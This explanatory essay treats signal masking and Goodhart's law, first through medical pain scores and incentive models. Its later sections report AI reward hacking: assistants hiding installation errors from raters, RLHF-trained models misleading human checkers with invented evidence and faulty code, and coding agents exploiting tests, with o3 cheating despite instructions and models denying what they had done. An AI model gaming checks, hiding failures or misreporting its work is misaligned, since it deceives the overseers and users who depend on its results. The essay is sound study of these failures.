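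The rule is of little use to people who misjudge *p*, and experience can mislead them. Someone with a 10% chance of treatable illness each time should keep the signal in the example above. But of people who silenced it on ten separate occasions, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) would have no treatable illness on any of them, and so no bad experience to correct their mistake. Nesse similarly warns doctors that many safe prescriptions don't guarantee that the next one will be safe.

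People in pain also have a motive to believe that the pain means nothing. Brand's patients switched off their warning device when it interrupted their work. Too little worry may be dangerous as well. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites evidence that people who are not prone to anxiety survive less well than people with average anxiety, partly because they have more fatal accidents in early adulthood. This evidence is observational, so something other than low anxiety could explain the difference.

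People can also err in the other direction. Some see a doctor about every minor symptom, and surgeons withheld morphine for decades because of a risk that the trials have not confirmed. The objection is therefore a reason to get help estimating *p*, not to leave every signal on. A doctor who has seen many sore backs can usually estimate the chance of serious illness better than the patient, though the patient knows better how bad the pain is.

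Neither of them needs an exact figure, because with *c* at 5 and *L* at 200, silencing the signal is the better choice at any chance below 2.5%. If the man thinks his risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, he should act on the average, 5.5%, and keep the signal. A test that told him which figure was right would let him silence the pain half the time, and would reduce his average cost from 5 units to 3.5. The test is therefore worth having if its price, discomfort and waiting time add up to less than 1.5 units.

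## Why would an optimiser judged by the signal choose masking?

The man with the sore back has to live with both the pain and any illness causing it, so he has reason to weigh one against the other. A clinic that earns its money by lowering his pain score doesn't suffer from the illness. Unless it has some other reason to care about the illness, it will do whatever lowers the score most cheaply. A small model shows when the cheapest option is masking.

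### A budget of eight

Suppose damage and signal both start at 10. Each unit of removal lowers the damage by 1, which also lowers the signal by 1. Each unit of masking lowers only the signal, by 1. After *r* units of removal and *m* units of masking, the damage is 10 − *r* and the signal is 10 − *r* − *m*. The optimiser has a budget of 8, and each unit of removal uses 4 of it, while each unit of masking uses 1. The judge sees only the signal and wants it low.

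| How the optimiser spends the 8 | Removal | Masking | Signal | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on removal | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Half on each | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| All on masking | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Masking alone gets the best score, but it leaves all the damage in place. Each unit of removal costs as much as four units of masking, so buying one leaves the signal 3 points higher than spending the same money on masking would.

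The prices are invented, but the result depends only on which option is cheaper. If removal were even slightly cheaper than masking, the optimiser would spend its whole budget on removal, and the judge would get what they wanted. A bigger budget doesn't help while masking is cheaper, because with 10 to spend the optimiser can mask the signal to zero, after which removal would earn nothing.

### When the two don't compete

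In practice, each extra unit of removal or masking usually costs more than the last, and the two may draw on different people or equipment. Suppose removal costs *r*²/2 and masking costs *m*²/8, with no shared budget, and the optimiser earns 1 for each point by which the signal falls. It then maximises *r* + *m* − *r*²/2 − *m*²/8. It increases each activity until the marginal cost reaches 1. That cost is *r* for removal and *m*/4 for masking, so the optimiser stops at *r* = 1 and *m* = 4. The signal falls to 5 and the damage to 9.

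Masking accounts for four-fifths of the fall in the signal, but it has not replaced any removal, since the optimiser would still choose one unit of removal if masking were impossible. If the cost of masking halved, the signal would fall to 1 and the damage would still be 9. The signal has become misleading, but the judge is better off than with no score.

Masking crowds out removal only when the two compete for the same effort. If the same nurses do both jobs, each job makes the other harder, which we can represent by adding *rm*/4 to the total cost. The optimiser's best choice is then four units of masking and no removal, which leaves the signal at 6 and the damage at 10.

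Economists study this as the multitask problem. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model that can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. Paying for one part of a job can draw effort away from the other parts. In the budget model, a nurse on a fixed wage might spend her whole budget of 8 on removal because she cares about her patients, bringing the damage down to 8. If the hospital then pays her for every point off the signal, she has a reason to switch to masking, which would leave the damage at 10.

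The fixed wage works better only because the nurse would have done some removal without a bonus. A nurse who does nothing without a bonus leaves the damage at 10 under either scheme. Stronger incentives help when the two kinds of work don't compete. If the optimiser with separate costs earns 2 per point instead of 1, it doubles both activities, and the damage falls to 8.

### Gaming, improvement and causes

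Whether a response to a score counts as masking depends on whether the rewarded behaviour causes the quality being scored or only results from it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) gives the example of a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. Applicants who hear of this contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company has encouraged improvement. If good engineers tend to contribute but contributing doesn't make them better, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores but not their skill.

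Under their formal definition, a score incentivises improvement if the population's average true quality is higher after everyone has responded to the score than it would have been without it. Otherwise, the score incentivises gaming.

This is close to the test for removal, which compares the damage with and without a remedy. But the definition classifies scores only by whether the average rose, and the size of the improvement and who gets it also matter. The optimiser with separate costs would count as improving because the damage fell from 10 to 9, even though most of its effect on the signal was masking. An average can also rise while some people get worse.

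An obvious precaution is to score people only on what causes the outcome. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde et al., 2026) uses the example of a bank in which income affects whether people repay a loan, while education is correlated with repayment only because both depend on social background. If the bank scores education, applicants can put their limited effort into qualifications that don't help them repay. If it scores only income, they put that effort into raising their income, which does help. Under some assumptions, including that everyone is able to change enough, a score based on causes makes no errors once people have adapted.

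But a score that rests only on a symptom can bring improvement too, as an example by Miller and colleagues shows. It has a cause, a true quality that depends on the cause plus chance, and a symptom that depends on the quality plus chance. Say these are training, skill and a portfolio of work. The company looks only at the portfolio. An applicant can increase training by *a* and polish the portfolio directly by *b*, at a cost of

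½(*C*₁₁*a*² + 2*C*₁₂*ab* + *C*₂₂*b*²), where *C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂² = 1.

The applicant maximises *b* minus this cost. The solution is *a* = −*C*₁₂ and *b* = *C*₁₁, so average skill changes by −*C*₁₂. Whether skill rises or falls therefore depends on the sign of *C*₁₂, which shows whether training and polishing make each other easier or harder.

| *C*₁₁ | *C*₂₂ | *C*₁₂ | Change in training | Change in portfolio | Change in average skill |
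|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

In the top row, polishing the portfolio by 1 costs 0.625 if the applicant does nothing else, but only 0.5 if they also train by 0.5. They train because it lowers the total cost of a good portfolio, even though in this example training adds nothing to the score directly. In the bottom row, training and polishing take up the same evenings, so the applicant trains less and ends up less skilled than before.

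The nurses' extra cost of *rm*/4 has the same effect as a positive *C*₁₂. If this term were negative, masking would make removal easier, as when a painkiller lets someone do the exercises that strengthen a bad knee. The optimiser would then choose about 6.7 units of masking and 2.7 of removal, which is more removal than it would do if masking were impossible, and the damage would fall to 7.3.

### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

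Miller and colleagues also prove that designing incentives for improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes. A general procedure for designing them would take any data and any costs of changing, and either produce a score that makes people improve or report that none exists. Someone who knows that open-source contributions and skill are linked could use this procedure to find out which causes the other.

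They would ask for a score that improves skill, and set the costs so that people can change only their contributions. If contributing builds skill, the procedure produces a suitable score. If skill leads to contributing, changing people's contributions can't alter their skill, so the procedure reports failure. They would learn the direction of the link from either result. They could work out the direction of every link in a network of causes by making one request per link.

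Observational data alone generally can't determine these directions, so a procedure that always succeeded would need causal knowledge from another source. The proof assumes that the network has no loops or hidden common causes, and that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average. This last assumption can fail, for example when a cause makes its effect more variable without changing the average.

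The theorem is less discouraging than it may sound. Miller and colleagues say that their results are "not hardness results per se", because experiments can reveal causes. A judge designing one score also doesn't need a procedure that works for every possible network. The judge of a new hangover pill, for example, already knows that a headache doesn't scar the liver, and has to find out only whether the pill acts on the liver or just on the headache.

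### What tips the balance

In the budget model, the optimiser compares how many points each route takes off the signal per unit of budget. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) reach the same rule for loan applicants in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*. Each applicant chooses the change that gives the most "bang per buck", which might be a money-management course for some and shifting spending between credit cards for others. If the change that does this is a real improvement, the bank can announce its true standard and applicants will try to meet it.

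The better choice can depend on how long the judge keeps counting. Suppose the judge adds each month's signal to a running total, masking wears off after a month, and removal lasts. Spending 4 on masking takes 4 points off the total, whenever the optimiser does it. Spending 4 on removal takes off one point every month, so removal gives the lower total only if the judge keeps counting for more than four months. If removal also takes two months to start working, the judge has to keep counting for more than six. A manager who expects to change jobs in three months would mask in both cases.

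Ahmadi and colleagues describe an earlier model by Harris and colleagues in which real improvement also carries over to later rounds and gaming does not. Judges in that model can encourage a wider range of good behaviour than they could in a single round. This helps only if the same optimiser is still there in later rounds to benefit.

Masking also does better when damage is expensive to observe. Suppose the judge examines the damage with probability *q* and scores the optimiser on the findings, and otherwise uses the signal. A unit of masking lowers the expected score by only 1 − *q*, while a unit of removal lowers it by 1. If a unit of removal costs four times as much as a unit of masking, removal is the better choice only when *q* is above three-quarters. A hospital can record every patient's pain score for almost nothing, but it can't afford to scan three-quarters of its patients.

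An optimiser can only choose a remedy it has found, however well that remedy would score. Suppose a search tries remedies at random, one in ten masks the signal, and one in a thousand removes the damage. After 20 tries, the search has an 88% chance of having found a masking remedy and a 2% chance of having found a removing one. After 3,000 tries, it has almost certainly found a masking remedy and has a 95% chance of having found a removing one. It then picks whichever scores better. More searching can therefore favour removal, but it can also turn up a rare trick that outscores everything else. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the second point about AI systems that generate many answers and keep the top-scoring one.

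AI training can also settle on an easy route when a better-scoring one exists. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studied training that makes a model's outputs more likely when they score above average. How strongly training reinforces an output also depends on how likely that output already is, so a common output with a decent score can gain probability faster than a rare one with an excellent score. Training may then stall on the common output for a very long time.

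They tested this by training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on requests with two constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint the answer met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, and rewarding it only for meeting both could work better. This was only a tendency, since in some cases the model learned both constraints quickly with half points and failed to learn them without.

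The experiment did not involve masking, but a judge who rewards every drop in the signal also gives partial credit. If an AI system's early attempts often mask the signal and rarely remove the cost, training may settle on masking even where removal would eventually have scored higher.

### Masking without intent

Brand's patients knew what they were doing when they switched off their warning device, but the budget model doesn't require an optimiser to know that it is masking. Suppose a company starts with 100 versions of a remedy, of which 99 remove some of the damage and lower the signal by 2, while one masks and lowers the signal by 8. Each round, the company copies each version in proportion to how much it lowers the signal, so masking versions multiply four times as fast as the others. After five rounds there are 1,024 masking versions for every 99 that remove damage, or 91% of the total.

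The company does not have to know that the successful versions mask the damage, just as Plato's cook did not have to be insincere. It kept the versions that scored well, and the damage did not affect which ones it kept.

Training an AI system works similarly, since it strengthens whatever produced a high score. So does revising a system's prompt and keeping the versions that score best. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary that the AI judge preferred. The system identified defects no more precisely than before.

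Intent still matters. A person who understands how the judge measures can find the best mask directly instead of by chance, and we would blame them for it. But good intentions are weak evidence that the cost was removed, because an honest company that selects by the signal can end up selling the same pill as a dishonest one.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Masking is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise the four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish.

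| Type | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It matches the goal imperfectly, so top scorers are partly lucky | The best of twenty useless pills went to volunteers who happened to sleep well |
| Extremal | The usual link breaks down at extreme values | A mild hangover usually means light drinking, but no hangover after ten drinks may mean the drinker is resistant |
| Causal | Changing the proxy doesn't change the goal | A painkiller stops the headache and leaves the liver as it was |
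| Adversarial | Someone exploits the proxy for their own ends | A manufacturer who knows that only the morning questionnaire counts adds a stimulant |

Masking belongs with the causal type because the signal is an effect of the damage, not its cause. It is also adversarial when the optimiser has worked out what the judge relies on and exploits it.

The type of failure affects what would help. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest to deal with, since a judge can allow for luck by discounting very high scores. Testing on more volunteers would also expose the twenty useless pills, but for the painkiller it would only give a more precise estimate of how well it stops headaches.

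*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form holds depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. If large gaps are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from those gaps.

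Masking can produce a gap between the signal and the true damage. Suppose that 995 of 1,000 remedies have signals within a point of the true damage, while the other five wipe out the signal and leave the damage unchanged. The signal would be an excellent guide to a remedy picked at random, but the five remedies with the best scores could all be masks.

### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

If a few bad cases can spoil a good proxy, a judge might look for a proxy that has none. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such a proxy is possible. It compares policies, which are rules for how to act in each situation. A proxy and a true goal are hackable if moving from one policy to another can raise the proxy while making the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy and the goal are unhackable.

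Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each cleaned room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because although it leaves out the kitchen, it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

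That safety no longer holds once the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic on half of its runs and nothing on the rest, it averages 0.5 on both the proxy and true value. Cleaning only the kitchen on every run scores 0 on the proxy but 1 in true value, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is available, a proxy is unhackable in only two uninteresting cases, where it ranks all policies in the same order as the true goal or where one of the two gives every policy the same score. In every other case, some change of policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. This is because each score is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and if two such sums both vary across policies and rank them differently, some small change will raise one and lower the other.

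Proving that a bad pair of policies exists doesn't show that an optimiser will move from the better policy to the worse one, or how much worse the result would be. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy might be safe in practice, for example under limited optimisation. They also show that any finite set of policies has at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of scores, but a judge's own proxy may not be part of such a pair.

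In the budget model, spending the whole budget on masking scores better on the signal than spending it all on removal, but removal leaves less true damage. The signal and the true damage are therefore hackable. Comparing masking with doing nothing would not show this, because the damage is 10 either way.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition with an explicit starting point, a base policy such as how people typically drive. The proxy has to correlate with the true goal under that policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy. By this definition, a clinic that now masks is reward hacking if it used to spend half its budget on removal, because the damage has risen from 9 to 10, but not if it used to do nothing, because the damage is no worse.

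Neither definition covers every case a patient might complain about. Someone who paid for a cure but got a treatment that only masked the symptoms has lost money and perhaps time, even if the damage is the same as it would have been without the treatment.

### Proxies that work

People routinely use proxies without disaster, as some models predict. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that people change whichever feature raises their score with the least effort. But in its model, responding to the score can never make anyone less qualified, and may make them more qualified.

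That result depends on the assumption that the link between features and qualifications stays the same after people respond, so an applicant who takes a course becomes as likely to succeed as similar people who had already taken it. This may be roughly right for training that builds skill. Masking breaks the assumption, because someone who feels no pain after taking a painkiller is not as healthy as someone who feels no pain without one. The model shows that scores work well where people can't easily change the signal without changing what it measures, but a judge can't use the model to find out whether that is the case.

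A proxy can also be wrong without misleading anyone. If every patient exaggerates their pain by 2 points, the scores are too high but still rank the treatments correctly. Shang and colleagues divide reward errors into harmful, harmless and helpful ones. If an output's mistaken reward is still below the AI system's current average, the error usually does little harm, since training won't favour that output. Errors about outputs that the system almost never produces also barely matter, although this guarantee weakens as training goes on.

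More surprisingly, scoring errors can help training. In one simulation, the best output earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one earned 0.8 and all the others earned −1. Training drifted to the mediocre output and stalled. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre output at −1, training went straight to the best one.

A judge that rewards masking may do no harm if the system would almost never produce the mask, but rewarding a mask that the system produces often is the kind of error that Shang and colleagues class as harmful. Their proofs cover a simplified model with a single input, and the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart in practice. They used the theory to predict which of 13 automated judges would train four language models best. Their predictions were usually better than the standard method's, but the correlation with the actual results stayed below 0.4.

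### What is wrong with optimising a proxy?

Philosophers also disagree about why optimising a proxy is sometimes bad. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth examines a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the true goal depends on several features of the world and the proxy omits some of them. If resources are limited and every feature uses some, an optimiser that fully maximises the proxy will reduce each omitted feature to its lowest possible value.

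Neth points out that the result may still be an improvement. In his example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy gives about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. A world that started with 3 units of each falls in value from 6 to 4.25, while one that started with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument depends on a mathematical condition. Neth considers it too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall low enough, and too strong, because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a simpler condition, which is that the world already contains some good that the proxy omits and whose complete loss nothing else could make up for. If that holds, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now.

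For masking, the omitted good is the work people already do to remove the cost. A hospital whose nurses treat infections has much more to lose when it starts paying by the pain score than a hospital that does nothing. Neth's condition also concerns only the long run, so it doesn't determine how soon the loss would come.

C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for people replacing their own rich values with a simplified metric. He objects that the metric distorts what they care about. Neth agrees that something goes wrong, but explains it by the bad outcomes that follow. The disagreement matters for the nurse who moved from a fixed wage to a bonus. If only her incentives changed, the hospital can undo the harm by restoring the fixed wage, but if years of bonuses have taught her to care about the pain score itself, she may keep masking after the bonus ends.

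## Has this happened where reported harm was the score?

That nurse is imaginary, but from 2012 to 2017 the US government paid hospitals partly based on what patients said about their pain. AI developers do something similar when they train a system on people's ratings or on automatic tests.

### Pain as a fifth vital sign

In the 1990s, many American doctors thought hospitals left too much pain untreated. Nurses routinely recorded four vital signs: temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. In 1995 James Campbell, then president of the American Pain Society, argued they should check pain just as regularly. The Veterans Health Administration adopted pain as the "fifth vital sign" in 1999. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, introduced standards requiring them to assess patients' pain. Nurses usually did this by asking patients to rate their pain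 from 0 to 10.

Recording a pain score on the chart makes pain harder to overlook. *Pain as the fifth vital sign*, a study of Portuguese hospitals that had adopted the idea from North America, cites several studies in which fewer patients reported moderate or severe pain after hospitals introduced scoring properly. It also cites a study of a single clinic where routine scoring did not seem to improve care. Where scoring works, the fall in reported pain is a real benefit. After an operation, the surgeon already knows why the patient hurts, so the pain adds little as a warning and is itself much of the harm.

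A patient's pain score doesn't measure the treatment's other effects. *The efficacy and safety of pain management before and after implementation of hospital-wide pain management standards* (Vila, Smith et al., 2005) examined a cancer hospital that had begun to treat pain according to patients' numerical scores. Satisfaction with pain treatment rose from 4.13 to 4.38 out of 5. Opioid over-sedation, which makes a patient dangerously drowsy and can slow their breathing, rose from 11.0 to 24.5 cases per 100,000 inpatient days. In a hospital with 200 occupied beds, that increase would mean about ten more cases a year.

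In 94% of these cases, staff had recorded before the reaction that the patient was becoming less alert, but the treatment rule was based on the pain score.

This differs from a painkiller that hides an infection, because over-sedation is a new harm that the score didn't measure. It may also go unnoticed, since a patient who is too drowsy to complain is unlikely to report a 9.

Judy Smetzer wrote in an early review that harmful reactions to opioids had increased as hospitals adopted the Joint Commission's standards. But neither her observation nor Vila's comparison can show that the standards caused the increase. American opioid prescribing had grown every year since the mid-1990s, so reactions might have become more common anyway. Staff newly trained in pain treatment may also have recorded reactions they would once have missed, and patients may have been sicker in the later period. A study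 could deal with most of these problems by also tracking, over the same months, similar hospitals that had not yet changed their rules.

### Paying hospitals for patients' answers

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, surveys patients after they leave hospital. It used to ask them how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. Medicare began publishing each hospital's results in 2008, and in October 2012 it began using them to set part of the hospital's payment.

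Little money depended on the pain questions. By the 2017 financial year, Medicare held back 2% of a hospital's basic payments and shared the money out by performance. Patients' experience made up a quarter of the performance score, and the pain questions made up about a tenth of that quarter, so they affected roughly 5 cents in every $100 of basic payments (0.02 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0005). Hospitals had other reasons to care, because the results were public and some employers tied doctors' pay to patient satisfaction. In a 2014 survey by Aleksandra Zgierska and colleagues, almost half of 155 doctors believed that pressure for better scores encouraged inappropriate care, including unnecessary opioids.

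Studies disagree on whether opioids improve the scores. Brian Sites and colleagues reported in 2018 that, among nearly 20,000 adults with conditions such as arthritis and back pain, those who used more opioids were more likely to be highly satisfied with their care. But in 2014, Tayler Schwartz and colleagues found no link between painkillers and satisfaction among more than 4,700 emergency patients. In 2017, Jay Lee and colleagues used data on about 31,000 surgical patients in 47 Michigan hospitals and found that hospitals that prescribed more opioids after surgery did not score better on the pain questions.

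Lee's study is the most relevant of these, because it used the same questions as the payment formula. It suggests that prescribing more opioids was a poor way to raise the score. Doctors may still have tried it, since anyone who wrongly believed that opioids would please patients had a motive to prescribe them. But the payments can't have started the national rise in prescribing, which began in the 1990s and peaked in 2012, the year the payments began.

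Medicare dropped the pain questions from the payment formula for the 2018 fiscal year. The agency said it knew of no studies linking the questions to prescribing, but wanted to remove any financial pressure doctors might feel. It replaced them in the survey with questions about how well staff talked to patients about pain, then dropped those too in 2019. Its decision was a precaution, so it isn't evidence that the payments had increased opioid prescribing.

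The hospital evidence is weak. Vila's study is consistent with the worry that treating patients to improve a score can harm them, but it is uncontrolled and comes from one hospital. The better data on payment show little sign of the effect critics feared. Doctors and nurses also had professional duties and could lose their licences, regardless of what the survey rewarded.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

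An AI system's behaviour changes in training because of a score, not because it might lose a licence. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the system's outputs, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then makes the system more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, but the ratings can't discourage faults that the raters can't see.

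Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this in theory in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the AI system observes everything that happens, while the rater sees only some of it, such as a log. The rater uses the log to form a belief about what happened, and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. Training on enough of these judgements favours whatever looks best to the rater.

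Suppose a piece of work is worth *G* and looks to the rater as if it is worth *G*ₒ. Its overestimation error is *G*ₒ − *G*, or zero if that is negative. An AI system shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference system if its average overestimation error is higher and its work looks better to the rater. The definition does not require any intent to deceive.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A rater who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install the software, or tried, failed and hid the message.

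Suppose, using invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 6, a failed one −5 and a computer left alone 0. The rater can recognise a working installation. When the log contains neither a success nor an error, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the work at −1.

| What the assistant does | True value if half of attempts work | How it looks | True value if a fifth of attempts work | How it looks |
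|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tries, and shows any error | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.8 | 0.4 |

If half of attempts work, hiding the errors raises the assistant's apparent value by 2 without changing the true value. If only a fifth work, the assistant should leave the computer alone, but attempting the installation and hiding the errors looks best. Training would then favour installations that lose 2.8 on average. Masking the errors then increases exposure to the harm, as a hangover pill does when it leads people to drink more.

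A more suspicious rater doesn't solve the problem. As long as the rater thinks a log without errors might mean that nothing went wrong, hiding a failure looks better than admitting it. A rater who always assumed a failure had been hidden would also penalise an assistant that had rightly done nothing on the computer.

An assistant can also give up some true value to reassure the rater, for instance by filling the log with needless detail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, the best-looking behaviour is either truly the best or involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

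The proof is about which behaviour would score best given unlimited comparisons, and real training may never find that behaviour. The proof also doesn't show how large the gap would be. The gap disappears if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the system behaves, but that case is unrealistic.

### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training would widen this gap with real people. They used two small language models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers didn't instruct the models to mislead anyone or design the rewards to encourage it.

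The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to check the answers, and ten students with programming experience to check the programs. For each task, the checkers judged outputs from before and after the training on 250 questions or problems, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

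For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other on careful judgements of similar arguments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Checkers' error rate | Wrong outputs that checkers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
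| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The failure stayed the same and only its visibility changed, so this column is close to a direct measurement of masking.

The trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. It also wrote partly faulty programs that passed every test the checkers tried, and its code was harder to read. Better writing may explain some of the extra approval, but it doesn't make a wrong answer correct.

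The checkers were poor at the task to begin with, and after one version of the training they were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between two answers. With an afternoon for each question, they might have caught most of the errors.

The programming reward was also deliberately weak. The model got the reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that checkers wrote only two or three simple tests. This imitated a hurried checker realistically, agreeing with the checkers' verdicts almost as well as they agreed with one another, but the result doesn't show what happens with a demanding judge. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce masking, but the models were small and are now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

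### Passing the check without solving the task

Most later evidence concerns coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs over many steps. An automatic test often determines their score. Such a test takes few resources to run but can leave some things unchecked.

An agent can get a passing score without having done the work, and this is not always masking.

| What the agent does | Test | Program | Result |
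|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | Passes | Works | The fault is gone |
| Makes an honest mistake | Fails | Faulty | The failure is visible |
| Exploits the test | Passes | Faulty | The agent has masked the failure |
| Copies a known solution | Passes | Works | No hidden fault, but a misleading measure of ability |

A faulty program can also pass a weak test by luck. This is an undetected mistake, and it counts as masking only if training or the agent's own search favoured the program because it passes the test.

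*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) uses a dataset that records whether the agent in each run earned the reward and whether it did so through an exploit. After cleaning, 2,386 of the runs had earned the reward through an exploit and 2,352 were ordinary successes. The two facts need separate records because the reward alone could not distinguish these groups. The near-even split is not a measure of how often agents cheat, because researchers had told the agents in the exploit group to look for exploits.

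Some proxy gaming is easy to notice. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length, then tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the model stopped giving answers in the required form. Its text grew until it reached the length limit, which cut off the final line, where the answer belonged. Anyone who wanted a yes or a no would notice the missing answer at once, but a program that passes its tests and fails in use may go unnoticed for months.

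### How often do coding agents do this?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found many such runs in 2025 when it examined OpenAI's o3 model. About 30% of runs involved an exploit on a set of AI research tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked, compared with fewer than 1% on a broader set of software tasks.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains how staff counted cases of reward hacking. For the research tasks, they inspected runs with unusually high scores, then read every run of any task where they had found an exploit. Reading every run turned up many more cases, because most failed attempts to exploit a task don't produce a high score. For the software tasks, where scores could not exceed 1, they had another AI model flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people had to check the results.

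Telling o3 not to cheat had little effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a table of METR's results in which o3 exploited the scoring in 80% of runs, both with the original instructions and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95% when the instructions asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended, and 70% with each of two other wordings. Differences of this size may be due to chance.

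ImpossibleBench, published by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini in 2025, makes exploits much easier to count by altering tests so that they contradict the written instructions. No program can then both follow the instructions and pass, so every pass is an exploit. On one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. In these runs the program passes the test without doing what the instructions ask, which fits the definition of masking. But the high rate comes from tasks with no honest way to pass, which are probably rare in ordinary work.

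In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted cheating in realistic hacking exercises, where an agent has to find a hidden code within set limits. Cheating meant any step outside those limits, such as searching the internet for the solution. An AI monitor read each run, and researchers checked the monitor against examples that people had identified. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

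The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the number of runs as 475 for each model. The Decoder reports these rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

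Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The gaps between neighbouring models in the table could easily be chance, but the gap between the top and the bottom is probably real. The table counts attempts, and AISI believes that none of them inflated its published results, because staff also read the records by hand. Asking the models could not replace reading the records, because they didn't reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, so a model that denied cheating wasn't necessarily lying.

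Rogero describes an audit by Cursor, a company that sells coding tools, of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of real software problems. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. A retrieved fix still works, so it might satisfy someone who only needed the software repaired, but counting it as a success misleads anyone who wants to know how the agent would do on a new problem.

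### An estimate that depends on how cheating counts

METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual metric, the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

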